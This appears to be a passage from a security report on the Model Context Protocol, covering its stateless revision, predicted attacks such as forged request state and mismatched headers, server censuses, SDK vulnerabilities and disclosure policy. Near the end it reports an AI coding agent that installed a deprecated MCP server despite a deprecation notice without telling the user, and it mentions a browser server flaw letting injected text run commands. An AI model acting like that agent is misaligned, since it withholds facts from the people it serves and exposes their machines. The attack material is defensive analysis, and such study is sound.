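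| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer in a login reply, if there is one, and must not use one login service's credentials at another |

The last two rules address the theft of credentials through a false login service. The client must reject a reply that lacks an issuer name if the login service has announced that it sends one, but may continue if the service has not announced this. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that checking the name gives no protection if the client got the expected name from an unvalidated source. The first 2.x versions of the Python SDK, released with or after the new revision, had this flaw.

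The rule on tokens has been in force longer, so it is a better test of what a specification can achieve. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates it to mid-2025, but the TypeScript SDK had no built-in check until October 2026, and developers still have to turn that check on. The rule on `Origin` headers had a similar history. A requirement in the specification evidently doesn't ensure that the libraries enforce it.

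The July revision also deprecates automatic registration, in which a client asks a login service for a new client ID. The replacement uses a web address as the client ID, and the login service fetches a description of the client from that address. Because a stranger chooses the address, the login service's developers need the same protection against request forgery as the developers of a page-fetching tool.

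### Akamai's predictions

In May 2026 the project published a draft of the revision for testing. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri analysed it for the security company Akamai in *The New MCP Specification*. They welcomed the end of session hijacking but predicted that attackers would exploit several of the new features. Their analysis describes possible attacks but reports no real ones, and it ends by promoting Akamai's own products.

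| Predicted problem | Rule in the final specification | Who has to make the check |
|---|---|---|
| The client alters stored state | The server must verify state that affects access or business logic | Server author, with a tool from the SDK |
| The client adds false metadata | None that makes the client's claims trustworthy | Server author |
| Headers disagree with the message | The server must reject the request | SDK, and the operator of any gateway |
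| Headers contain secrets | Limits on format and data type | Server author and operator |
| A panel contains malicious web content | The host must isolate the panel, according to Akamai | Host developer and server author |

Zavodchik told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries are now "entirely dependent on how developers implement them". That overstates the case for the header check, because an SDK can perform it for every server built on that SDK. According to the analysis, the revision also forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1 rules, but those rules predate the revision and login is still optional.

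### State that the client can alter

Suppose a tool deletes files and needs the user's confirmation. Under the old protocol, the server could keep the call open while it waited for the answer. Under the new one, the server ends the call with a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question and may include a string called `requestState`. The client asks the user, then repeats the call with the answer and the same string. Any copy of the server can continue, because the string contains the necessary information.

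*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a possible attack. The server's text records that the process is at step 1 and lists three files to delete. A malicious client changes the step to 2 and replaces the three files with a system file. If the server trusts the altered text, it skips the confirmation and deletes the system file.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to treat the text that the client sends back as if an attacker had written it. If the text affects access or business logic, the server must protect it, for example with an HMAC, a code computed from the text and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code for an altered text. The server should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a description of the original request in what it protects. Otherwise an attacker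 could reuse a genuine text in another context. Even then, the same user can send the same text twice, so a server that gives out a one-time refund has to keep its own record of refunds given.

The HMAC proves that the text came from the server, but not that a person approved anything. The client reports the user's answer, and a malicious client can report a yes the user never gave, as it could under the old protocol. The server must therefore check whether the user has permission to delete the files.

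Zavodchik and his colleagues say that the specification leaves the protection entirely to server developers. The TypeScript SDK provides a function, `createRequestStateCodec()`, that signs and checks the text. But Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide to the 2.x beta, shows that developers have to connect the function to the server themselves. If they don't, their code receives the client's text unchecked. The SDK can't fully automate this because all copies of a server need the same secret key, which only the developer can supply. But it could reject unsigned text unless the developer explicitly allowed it.

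### Metadata and headers

A client can add its own fields to `_meta`. Zavodchik and colleagues give the example of a client that labels itself an authenticated administrator. The November 2025 revision already reserved some names in `_meta`, according to the Model Context Protocol guide, although Zavodchik and colleagues describe it as new. Every request must now include it, so developers may be more tempted to rely on it. A server should take the user's identity only from a verified token. The SDK can't enforce this, because developers decide what their own fields mean.

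The new headers repeat parts of the message so that a *gateway*, a program in front of the server, can handle it without reading the body. Suppose a company's gateway blocks outsiders from a tool called `delete_account`. An attacker could write `get_forecast` in the `Mcp-Name` header and `delete_account` in the body. The gateway would read the header and let the request through, and a server that doesn't check that the header matches the body would run `delete_account`.

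The Model Context Protocol specification requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers and body disagree, so the attack fails if the server follows the new revision. But a server that also supports older revisions has no rule for comparing headers and body in an old-style request, so an attacker can avoid the check by labeling the request as old. The specification therefore recommends that gateways that make security decisions from these headers reject older versions. This also blocks legitimate clients that have not upgraded, so an operator who wants to support them needs a gateway that reads the body.

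A gateway can also misread a correct header. Names with unusual characters are sent encoded in Base64, and the gateway has to decode them before comparing them with its list. If it compares the encoded text instead, an attacker may be able to hide a forbidden tool by encoding its name.

Server authors can also mark a tool's arguments for copying into headers, with a setting called `x-mcp-header`. A gateway can then use a field such as `region` to choose a data centre. A client that follows the specification has to copy marked values, so if an author marks a password, it may end up in the logs of every proxy and load balancer that reads the headers. The SDK can check that a marked argument is a short text or a whole number, but it can't reliably distinguish a password from a region, so the author has to choose carefully. Operators can limit the damage by keeping these headers out of their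 logs.

### Web panels and background tasks

*MCP Apps* is an extension that lets a server display a panel, such as a form or dashboard, inside the host. An attacker might save a customer comment containing a script, which another user's panel might later run. According to Zavodchik and colleagues, the host must put each panel in a sandboxed frame, which keeps the script from taking over the rest of the application. The script could still steal data from its own panel or show a false login form. To prevent this, the server's developer has to convert stored text so that the browser displays it instead of running it, as on any website.

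They also expect attackers to start resource-intensive background tasks and then disconnect. Disconnecting cancels an ordinary request, but a task is meant to continue without a connection. Server operators therefore need to limit how many tasks each user can run.

### Retries and caches

The revision also creates work that Akamai's list does not include. A client can no longer resume a broken stream of replies and has to send the request again with a new ID. If the server had already made a payment when the connection failed, the second request may trigger another one. Developers can guard against this by having the client send a payment reference and the server refuse to process the same reference twice. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) lists retries among the concerns that move to other layers.

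Servers must also mark resources and lists as `public` or `private` to show whether a shared cache may store them. If a developer marks a customer's invoice as public, a cache could give it to the next customer who requests the same address. The result would resemble the TypeScript leak, even if the SDK sent every reply to the right connection.

### Why the old behaviour remains

The Model Context Protocol project now has a policy of keeping deprecated features in the specification for at least twelve months. The older SSE transport, which put session IDs in web addresses, is deprecated and can't be removed before July 2027 under the normal schedule. According to the project's registry of deprecated features, that date only makes a feature eligible for removal, and the maintainers may remove it later. Zuplo notes an exception for security problems, which shortens the wait to ninety days.

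The maintainers deleted sessions and the opening handshake from the new revision without putting them through this process. Older revisions still contain both, and the specification sets no date for ending support for those revisions, so software that uses an older revision can keep using sessions indefinitely.

The SDKs make it easy to keep using the old protocol. In the 2.x beta of the TypeScript SDK, a client or server set up in the usual way still uses the old protocol, and the new one requires a different function or an extra setting. `createMcpHandler()`, the recommended function for HTTP servers, accepts both by default. A developer can turn off the old protocol, but older clients then can't connect.

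A client that supports both versions of the protocol can also be less protected than its developer expects. With automatic selection, the client tries the new version first and falls back to the old one if it doesn't recognise the server's answer. A malicious server can answer as an old server would and regain the ability to send the user unexpected questions. In the TypeScript SDK, the login checks don't have this problem because they apply to both versions once the developer has turned them on.

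### How many servers have moved

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, measured the change on a random sample of 1,000 servers from the official MCP registry. They sent each server one request in the new style and one in the old, without logging in, on October 24 and again on November 24:

| Response | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
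| Both | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Login required | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable or unclear | 82 | 176 |

Of the servers that revealed a version, 79.7% supported only the old protocol in October and 72.9% in November. A larger share, 523 of 549 or about 95%, still accepted the old protocol in November. This figure matters more for security because the old code on those servers can still run, although accepting the old handshake does not prove that a server uses sessions.

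The fall from October to November is weak evidence of a general trend. Only 27 of the 422 old-protocol servers that remained visible added the new protocol, and all 27 kept the old one. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single domain. Another 62 old-protocol servers became unreachable, which also lowered the percentage.

At least 80 of the 499 servers using the old protocol in October were first listed after the revision. Their developers may have used an older library or a 2.x library with its default settings. At least 581 of the 1,000 entries first appeared in the registry more than about four weeks after the revision, so at most 419 of the 499 could be older.

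The sample excludes private company servers and cannot show what servers do after a login. The new authorization rules matter most for the servers that require a login.

### Old flaws in the new libraries

The 2.x versions of the TypeScript and Python SDKs support the new revision. By late October, advisories had described five flaws in them:

| Flaw | Affected 2.x versions | Also in 1.x |
|---|---|---|
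| Replies sent to the wrong client (CVE-2026-111770) | TypeScript server, 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | Yes, until 1.26.0 |
| Tokens for another service accepted (CVE-2026-111771) | TypeScript server, 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | Yes |
| Credentials forwarded after a redirect (CVE-2026-111769) | TypeScript client, 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | Yes |
| Memory exhausted by large arguments (CVE-2026-111768) | TypeScript server, 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 | Yes |
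| Credentials sent to a false login service (GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99) | Python client, 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 | Yes |

All of these flaws also existed in 1.x, so the maintainers most likely carried the faulty code or the missing check into the new version. The revision had rules against two of them, the acceptance of other services' tokens and the false login service, but it could not have prevented the wrong-client flaw.

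Some of the unsafe servers on 2.x were not using the new protocol. The README examples connected a shared server object to a transport by hand, and according to the beta guide, a server set up this way uses only the old protocol. A developer could therefore install the new library, copy its official example and still be running the old protocol with the same leak.

None of the five flaws is in the code for signed state or header comparison. That is weak evidence that this code is sound, because few servers use the new protocol yet and researchers have had only a few months to examine it.

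## How far a library flaw spreads, and how to count it

OX Security gave three numbers for the reach of the stdio problem: 150 million downloads, 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. None counts the machines that an attacker could have taken over. To count those machines, a researcher would need to know which products contain the faulty code, how many copies are running, who can reach them, and which have the settings that make the flaw dangerous.

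### Routes from a library into a product

The flaws in the MCP SDKs reached other software by six routes:

| Route | Case | What a search has to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct dependency | Servers that used the TypeScript SDK's slow pattern for resource addresses | The SDK's version in the project's dependency files |
| Transitive dependency | Applications that got an old TypeScript SDK through mcp-handler | The SDK's version in the lockfile |
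| Wrapper library | LangChain's adapter, which passes commands to the SDK's launcher | The wrapper's own function names |
| Unsafe default | The check against DNS rebinding, which the TypeScript and Python SDKs left off | A missing setting |
| Copied example | Servers based on the fastify README, which shared one server object | A pattern in the developer's own code |
| Gap in the specification | Session IDs that the Python and Ruby SDKs did not tie to a user | The same behaviour in every SDK, tested one by one |

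A dependency scanner works well for direct and transitive dependencies, and it can also find the SDK behind a wrapper. If the flaw is an unsafe default, the version number shows whether the library contains a check but not whether the check is turned on. Copied code has no version number for the scanner to match.

A single flaw can spread by several routes. The leak between clients reached developers who installed the TypeScript SDK directly, users of mcp-handler, and people who copied a README. Adding up the counts for each route would count some products twice. By contrast, no shared library is known to have spread the request forgery that Stanciuc reported at Google, JPMorgan Chase and three other organisations.

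Code generators cause much the same problem as copied examples. Orval, for example, writes MCP code from a description of a web service. Versions before 7.18.0 inserted text from the description without sanitizing it, so a malicious description could put an attacker's code into a developer's project (He et al.). Updating Orval prevents new cases but doesn't fix the files it has already written.

A server's version doesn't always determine its SDK version either. Developers often *pin* a server, which means fixing its version number to get the same code every time. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that pinned MCP servers silently downloaded new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight. This can happen when the pin covers only the server's own package and the server accepts a range of versions for its libraries. Two people who install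 the same server a month apart may then run different SDK versions. Both security fixes and malicious releases can spread this way without any effort from users.

### Downloads, projects and machines

A download is one transfer of a package from a registry such as npm. If a company's automated tests reinstall every library 20 times a day, they produce 5,000 downloads of each library in 250 working days, all for one project. At that rate, 30,000 such projects would account for 150 million downloads a year. Download counts can also understate how widely a package is used, because a company may fetch it once and distribute it to hundreds of machines from its own store.

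A dependent project is one whose code uses the SDK. The count depends heavily on which projects a researcher includes. Majeed and colleagues ran 46 searches on GitHub, which returned 21,355 repositories. After they removed duplicates, very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, 6,994 remained. Their classifier labelled 1,727 of these as host applications, about a twelfth of the number the searches returned.

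A running instance is a copy of the program in operation. A server that 3,000 people run on their laptops is one project with 3,000 instances. An abandoned experiment on GitHub also counts as one project, even if nobody runs it.

An instance is reachable if the attacker can send it input, so the number of reachable instances depends on the attack. A scan of the internet would find the LangFlow installations that their owners put on the public internet, but none of the localhost servers that DNS rebinding threatens. The leak between clients can happen without an attacker, when two ordinary users are active at the same time.

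An exploitable instance is reachable, runs an affected version, and has the configuration that the flaw requires. This is the number that matters most for security, and also the hardest to get. Here is how quickly it can shrink, using **invented figures** for the leak between clients:

| Condition | Share of the previous group | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the SDK | | 10,000 |
| Uses HTTP | 40% | 4,000 |
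| Shares one server object between clients | 25% | 1,000 |
| Has not installed the fix | 60% | 600 |

In this example, 6% of the dependent servers are exploitable, assuming each has one running copy and more than one user. A headline that counted all of the SDK's dependents would overstate the number of exploitable servers by a factor of almost 17.

The 25% is probably the least reliable input. Public registries give some idea of how many servers use HTTP, and lockfiles show versions, but a researcher has to read each server's code to see whether it shares an object. If the true share were 10%, the result would be 240 servers, and at 50% it would be 1,200.

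Each percentage must also describe the group left by the previous step. Suppose 60% of all servers lack the fix, but 90% of those that share an object lack it, because the update breaks them and their developers go back to the old version. The answer would then be 900.

### What OX's numbers can support

OX's announcement gives the three headline figures, and other pages and reports help to explain them. The table adds OX's count of LangFlow installations, which is much narrower:

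| Figure | What it counts | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million downloads | Transfers of SDK packages | Many developers would notice a change to the SDKs |
| 7,000 servers | Public addresses with stdio active, according to VentureBeat | Thousands of installations that can start stdio servers are on the open internet |
| 200,000 instances | An extrapolation from the 7,000 | A guess at the total, if the ratio behind it is right |
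| 915 LangFlow installations | Results from the search engine Shodan | A rough ceiling on exploitable copies of one product that Shodan could see |

OX Security links the downloads to the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs. Developers who build only servers also download these packages, but they never use the code that launches servers. OX's download figures are also inconsistent. *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* has "50M+ downloads" in its text. One figure is presumably a typing error, but it matters little to the risk which one is correct, since neither can be converted into a number of machines at risk.

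The 7,000 figure is closer to a count of what an attacker could reach. A stdio connection has no network address, so a scan can't find one directly. The scan presumably found web applications that can start stdio servers. Some of these may require a login, run in a sandbox or accept only commands their owner has chosen. OX ran commands on six live platforms, which proves the attack works in practice but doesn't show what share of the 7,000 was vulnerable.

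VentureBeat says OX extrapolated the 200,000 from "that ratio" but doesn't explain the ratio. The two numbers imply about 28 further instances for every public one. If those are on private networks, an attacker on the internet can't connect to them directly and would need, for example, a malicious web page or an account inside the company. The article later changes the estimate to 200,000 *developers*, and then to 200,000 servers that OX "documented", although OX had written "up to" 200,000.

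The LangFlow figure from OX Security is the most useful of the four because it comes from a named search for a named product that gave anyone a session token. It is still not a confirmed count of victims, since an owner could have put a separate login in front of LangFlow.

The security company Knostic also used Shodan and found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. If they chose those servers at random, they could be 95% confident that at least 97.5% of the 1,862 would do the same. But an open tool list isn't necessarily a flaw, since the operator of a public weather server, for example, may want strangers to use it. Knostic's count doesn't confirm or refute OX's 7,000, because Knostic looked for MCP servers and OX looked for products that can launch them.

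### Counting published vulnerabilities

He et al. counted flaws instead of machines. They started with 119 CVE records and removed 11 that were duplicates, withdrawn or not yet filled in, 72 that concerned something else called MCP, 8 that mentioned the protocol only in passing, and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed. That left 24 flaws, with 11 in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in SDKs. Fourteen of the 24 are Critical and seven are High, which together make up 87.5% of the total.

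Two reviewers checked 30 of the excluded records and agreed with the exclusions. He and colleagues wrongly say that they kept every known high-severity case from public advisories. Their list lacks CVE-2025-66416, the Python half of the DNS rebinding problem, and CVE-2026-25536, the first leak between clients in the TypeScript SDK. It also lacks the Critical flaws in mcp-remote and the MCP Inspector, although the paper mentions the Inspector flaw in its review of earlier work.

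These gaps matter most for the SDK category. Only two of the dataset's five SDK records concern an official library, and OX Security lists one of the others, CVE-2026-22688, under a product called WeKnora. Adding the two missing records would double the number of official SDK records to four.

The dates are too coarse to show a trend. Fourteen records appear under January 2025 because the researchers' software turned "2025" into January 1 of that year. A maintained version of the dataset has grown since the paper, but the published percentages describe only the original 24 records.

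He and colleagues advise operators to fix the TypeScript SDK's regular-expression flaw by installing version 1.25.1 or later, but 1.25.1 is still vulnerable and the fix is in 1.25.2. A researcher who used their threshold to count patched servers would wrongly include those running 1.25.1.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) has a larger collection, with 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Of these, 35 came from CVE records. The other 18 presumably came from a second search, which covered the advisories and public issues of 100 popular server projects. If so, searching CVE records alone would have missed about a third. The collection covers only servers, so it can't show whether SDK flaws are rarer.

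Neither dataset measures how many people a flaw affects. A flaw in the TypeScript SDK counts the same as a flaw in a server with five users, so the ratio of 11 server flaws to 5 SDK flaws doesn't show which group endangers more people.

### Scanning thousands of servers

*Same Name, Different Server* examines the servers themselves. In August 2026 its author, Kraishan, downloaded all 21,643 entries in the official MCP registry and found usable source code for 14,353. A program then searched that code for 31 patterns in eight classes, such as listening on every network interface or disabling login.

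Such patterns produce many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 42 findings by hand in each of the seven classes with findings. For exposure without a login, 30 of the 42 were real. The scanner had flagged 9.57% of the servers for this, and multiplying by 30/42 reduces the share to about 6.8%. For command injection, only 7 of the 42 were real, which lowers the estimate from 152 servers to about 25. The corrected share of servers with any high-severity problem is roughly 7.6%.

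According to the paper's conclusion, one in nine scanned servers exposes something without a login. That figure is too high even before correction, because one in nine (11.1%) is the share of servers with a high-severity finding of *any* kind.

The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for problems the scanner missed. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained a real problem. If those 120 were typical, the scanner missed a problem in about 4,000 of the 248,817 files it read, though the paper treats the 1.7% rate as small. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the true share of servers with a problem could be well above 7.6%.

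The census also can't show which servers are exploitable, because Kraishan did not run or contact any of them. For example, a server whose code listens on every interface may be behind a firewall. One person alone judged which findings were real. A third of the registry had no usable code. None of the eight classes checks for a vulnerable SDK version, so a server with a known library flaw and otherwise careful code would count as clean.

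*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, an earlier study by Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), examined the security and maintainability of 1,899 open-source servers. According to Kraishan's summary, it reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them, or about 137. The similarity to 7.6% is probably a coincidence. Kraishan warns that differences between such studies may come from their scanners, and agreement between them may too.

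The number of MCP servers depends on which registries are counted and when. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry, which had 3,510 active servers on April 30, 2026 and 18,966 on July 28. If a flaw had affected the same 1,000 servers on both dates, the affected share of the registry would have fallen from 28% to 5% even though no server had been fixed. Studies therefore need to report the number of affected servers and the date along with the percentage.

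### Following versions through a dependency graph

Research on older package registries offers a better method. A *dependency graph* has a point for every package and an arrow from each package to the libraries it uses. A researcher can follow the arrows backwards from a faulty library to find every package that depends on it, directly or indirectly. If 200 packages use an SDK directly and another 1,500 depend on it only through those 200, a search of direct dependencies finds only 200 of the 1,700.

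The historical model is *Small World with High Risks* (2019), a study of npm by Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues. According to Kraishan's summary, it showed that the package graph concentrates risk in a small set of maintainers. A year earlier, Decan, Mens and Constantinou had traced how vulnerabilities spread through npm's dependency network. The MCP project concentrates risk in a similar way, since one organisation maintains all ten official SDKs.

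To apply this to a particular flaw, a researcher also needs to know which versions are in use. The same version range can resolve to different versions on different days, so the researcher must work out the dependency graph for a given date. Where available, lockfiles are better evidence than ranges.

There may not yet be a study that follows versions of the MCP SDKs in this way, but existing work covers parts of the task. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) lists the 20 libraries that MCP servers use most in each programming language. The lists include both MCP software and general libraries such as axios and requests, which send web requests. A flaw in one of these general libraries could also spread widely among MCP servers, and a study limited to the SDKs would miss it.

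To identify MCP servers on npm, Li and Gao searched for packages with "mcp" in the name and kept those that depended on a known SDK. They assumed that every MCP server must use an SDK, but developers can implement the protocol without one. The filter is a reasonable way to find the servers that use a given SDK, but it can't show what share of all servers they make up.

Kraishan's data would be a good starting point for a full study. The registry records which packages a server uses and which versions it accepts, so a researcher could trace those packages to their SDKs. The resulting dependency graph would still leave out private company software and the links between hosts and servers, which are in configuration files. It would also show only which versions projects accept, so researchers would have to read a sample of the code to estimate how many projects use the SDK in the unsafe way.

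### One repair or thirty

The usual argument for fixing a flaw in the library is that many separate repairs are unlikely to all succeed. Suppose 30 projects must each repair the same flaw, and each gets it right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all 30 succeed is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. On average, three projects remain vulnerable. To have even a 50% chance that all 30 succeed, each project would need a probability of almost 0.98.

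Now suppose the SDK's maintainers repair the flaw once, with a 0.99 probability of getting it right. If each project then has a 0.99 probability of installing the update, the chance that all 30 are safe is 0.99³¹, or about 73%. But if that probability is only 0.9 for each project, the chance is back to about 4%. A fix in the library therefore helps only as far as projects find it easier to install an update than to write their own repair. Installing an update is usually easier because it doesn't require understanding the flaw, but it may not be if the update breaks the project's code.

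The 4% also makes separate repairs look worse than they are. On average, 27 of the 30 projects would be safe, and their users benefit even if the others fail. The figure is most relevant to an attacker who needs only one vulnerable target and doesn't care which.

It is also doubtful that projects succeed or fail independently. Flowise and Upsonic both failed to block dangerous commands because both permitted `npx`. When projects tend to make the same mistake, they also tend to succeed together, so the chance that all 30 succeed is normally higher than 4%. Assuming independence can also overestimate how many registry entries change. Bharti reports that about 1.5% of entries changed each day, which would mean 36% within 30 days if the changes were spread evenly at random. The real figure was about 12%, because the same servers kept changing.

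With the numbers above, the shared repair also has a 1% chance of leaving all 30 projects vulnerable while their developers believe the projects are safe. Thirty separate repairs would almost never all fail, but the maintainers can correct a shared mistake with one more release.

The best argument for fixing the library is that a safe default also protects projects that don't exist yet, which the arithmetic leaves out. The official registry gained more than 15,000 servers in the 89 days that Bharti studied, so over 80% of the servers listed in late July had been added in that time. Some were older programs that their owners had only just listed. But any new server built with the current SDK gets its safe defaults, and the developer doesn't have to repair anything. Based on the census, Kraishan similarly recommends that frameworks listen only on the local machine by default and require a login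 unless the developer explicitly turns it off.

### When a fix in the library cannot help

In some cases, the library lacks information that only the application has, such as who wrote a command for the stdio launcher.

In other cases, updating the library is not enough, and the developer must also act. According to KIberblick, this applies to three of the five TypeScript flaws from October 2026. A survey of installed versions would undercount the servers vulnerable to these three. One of them is the new leak between clients, where version 2.3.0 at least makes the unsafe code fail visibly.

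A library update also doesn't fix code from outside the library, such as JPMorgan's own tool for fetching pages or ChatMCP's own client. Even when the faulty code is in the SDK, the update reaches an unmaintained project only if its dependencies update automatically. In Kraishan's census, servers in archived repositories, which their owners have closed to changes, had about 1.5 times the odds of a high-severity finding after adjustment for size, age and popularity. Users of such a server have to replace it, take over its maintenance or remove its access to anything valuable.

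## How these flaws are found, disclosed and patched

Under the MCP project's policy, researchers report a flaw in an official library privately through GitHub. The maintainers then work out which other official libraries share it, so that all the fixes and advisories can come out together. In practice, the advisories for DNS rebinding came out over five months, and some fixes were in public releases weeks before the maintainers announced the flaws. Teams that build on the libraries must then install each fix and, for several flaws, also change their own code.

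### Reading code and running hostile programs

The official SDKs are open source, so anyone can search them for missing checks. The researcher who reported the stream hijacking in the Ruby SDK then compared all ten SDKs, and OX found Letta's hidden stdio option by reading its source code.

Running a malicious server or client shows how a program handles hostile data. Billières did this with a server that gave out false login addresses. GitLab lists another Python SDK flaw that a malicious server could trigger. A tool can come with a schema for its results, and the schema can refer to a definition stored elsewhere. When the client checked a result, its validation library opened whatever address the server had put in the schema, which could lead to the client's private network or to a file on its disk. The library did this by default, so the SDK itself had inherited an unsafe default from upstream.

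*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes similar tests on servers already running on the internet. The researchers fully tested 414 of 640 confirmed servers, and 68 of the flaws they found received GitHub advisories.

Ordinary users discover some flaws when they notice something odd. By July 2025, a public report had described how the TypeScript SDK mixed up replies between sessions. The advisory came about seven months later, and attackers could have read the report in the meantime.

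### Automated comparison with the specification

Two papers use the name MCPGuard for different work. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mainly surveys attacks on MCP servers and the scanners that look for them. One of these scanners uses three AI agents, a hacker, an auditor and a supervisor, to probe a server through the server's own tools. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the Python and TypeScript SDKs with a program that looks for rules in the MCP specification that the SDKs don't enforce.

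Some rules are in a machine-readable schema, such as the rule that the `costPriority` field must contain a number from 0 to 1. The program compares the schema with the Python SDK's definition of the field, finds that the SDK accepts any number, and confirms this by submitting 1001.

Other rules are sentences in the documentation, such as a ban on sending a client a type of question it doesn't support. The program handles these in four steps:

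1. It collects sentences with words such as "MUST".
2. It searches the SDK for functions that mention the same terms, and selects up to 4,000 characters of code.
3. It asks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three times whether this code leaves out the required check, and keeps the case if the majority of the answers are yes.
4. It examines the surrounding code and, where possible, runs a test that breaks the rule.

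The last step removed most of the model's suspicions:

| Type of rule | SDK | Suspected gaps | Confirmed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Python | 26 | 11 |
| Schema | TypeScript | 18 | 16 |
| Documentation | Python | 21 | 2 |
| Documentation | TypeScript | 18 | 3 |

Only 5 of the 39 suspected flaws the model reported were real. The model saw a small piece of code at a time, and the check that seemed to be missing was often elsewhere. In one case, the function it read did not check whether the session had started, but an outer layer of the SDK had already rejected the request. The five confirmed flaws are documented discoveries by an AI model, although an ordinary program chose which code the model read.

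Seven gaps occur in both SDKs, so the 32 findings represent 25 different gaps. Most are minor. Of the 27 schema findings, 21 concern badly formatted values, such as text that isn't a valid web address. These values are dangerous only if later code trusts them. Sun and colleagues sent malformed values to 32 public servers built in TypeScript, and all 32 accepted an invalid website address and an invalid icon address during the opening handshake. This is good evidence that a gap in an SDK reaches the servers built on it, but it doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the gap. They also sent a malformed address in a request for data, and 15 of the 21 servers that offered this feature rejected it.

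The method can also miss serious flaws. The Python version tested, 1.26.0, let a stranger with a stolen session ID use someone else's session, but the results list no authorization gap for Python. The specification recommended tying sessions to users but did not require it, and the tool looks for mandatory rules.

The MCP project's own conformance tests found none of the 25 gaps. Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks, because these tests mainly send valid messages and observe the replies. A test client that uses an official SDK may also block invalid messages before they are sent, so the server looks safe because it never received the attack. Sun and colleagues therefore used a client that contained no SDK code.

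Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, examined all ten official SDKs. They included optional rules and used ordinary code analysis to select functions for a language model to read. They report 1,270 unimplemented rules and consider 1,265 of them exploitable.

The second number is far too high to be a count of vulnerabilities. The researchers estimate that 14% of the 1,270 items from the first stage, or about 178, are false alarms, yet the second stage removed only five. Their main example is also weak. They point out that the Python SDK does not tell clients when a server's tools change, so a malicious server could change them unnoticed. But someone who controls a server could leave out that notice with any SDK.

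The smaller sample of 26 reports that Yang and colleagues submitted to maintainers is more convincing. Maintainers acknowledged 20 and gave five a high priority. However, 20 of the 26 reports went to the Python SDK, so they provide little evidence about most of the other SDKs. They say the maintainers considered it impractical to handle all the findings one by one and invited them to add their tool to the project's conformance testing. That would help with the growing problem of programs producing suspected flaws much faster than volunteers can check them.

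### The project's disclosure policy

Until early 2026, researchers could report flaws in the SDKs to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. According to Belt, Anthropic had removed the MCP project's repositories from its HackerOne programme by February 19, 2026, and reports now go to the affected repository on GitHub.

The Model Context Protocol security policy, as it stood in July 2026, sets out the following process:

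1. The researcher files a private report on the affected repository. The policy forbids reporting security problems in public issues or discussions.
2. The maintainers of that SDK assess whether other official SDKs have the same flaw, and contact the maintainers of those that might.
3. If the specification itself is at fault, they discuss it with its maintainers.
4. The affected SDKs release their fixes and advisories together.
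5. GitHub assigns a CVE number. It is one of the organisations authorised to do so.

The fourth step matters because an advisory for one SDK tells attackers what to try on the others.

The policy covers flaws such as bypassed logins, stolen tokens, session hijacking and access to another customer's data. It excludes a list of intentional behaviours. It also excludes crashes that one side of a stdio connection causes on the other, unless an attacker can reach the same code over a network or use it to escape a sandbox. The maintainers treat excluded crashes as ordinary bugs.

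The repository of reference servers is ineligible for vulnerability reports under its own policy. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that the security company Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in archived reference servers. One flaw, in a server that controls a web browser, lets injected text run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025.

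This is a defensible use of their time, but people still install the deprecated servers. Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million downloads of them since July 2025. It studied only sessions that involved a deprecated server, and in most of them the AI coding agent seemed to have taken the package name from its training data. One agent looked the package up, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

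### What the Security Interest Group does

The Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group is the first contact for security questions that don't belong to a single repository. According to its charter, the group passes each question to the team responsible and helps researchers who have filed a private report but can't reach the right maintainer. It also writes the project's security guidance and studies threats such as malicious packages.

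The group may be most useful for coordination. The Model Context Protocol charter lists shared security defaults among the topics the group handles with the SDK maintainers, and differing defaults were the problem with DNS rebinding. The group doesn't repair the SDKs or decide how login works. Anyone can join, and it publishes its meeting notes, so it would be a poor place to discuss the details of an unfixed flaw.

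### How well the SDKs coordinated

The advisories for DNS rebinding in the Go, Java and Rust SDKs came out 120, 126 and 155 days after those for TypeScript and Python. During that time, attackers could read how the attack worked against the first two SDKs and try it on servers built with the other three.

The rule on joint release may be newer than this case. It was in the policy by July 2026, so a fairer test is the redirect flaw, which let both the Python and TypeScript clients send credentials to another domain. The TypeScript fix came 25 days after the Python one. That gap is much shorter than four months, but anyone who read the new Python code in September had good reason to look for the same flaw in TypeScript.

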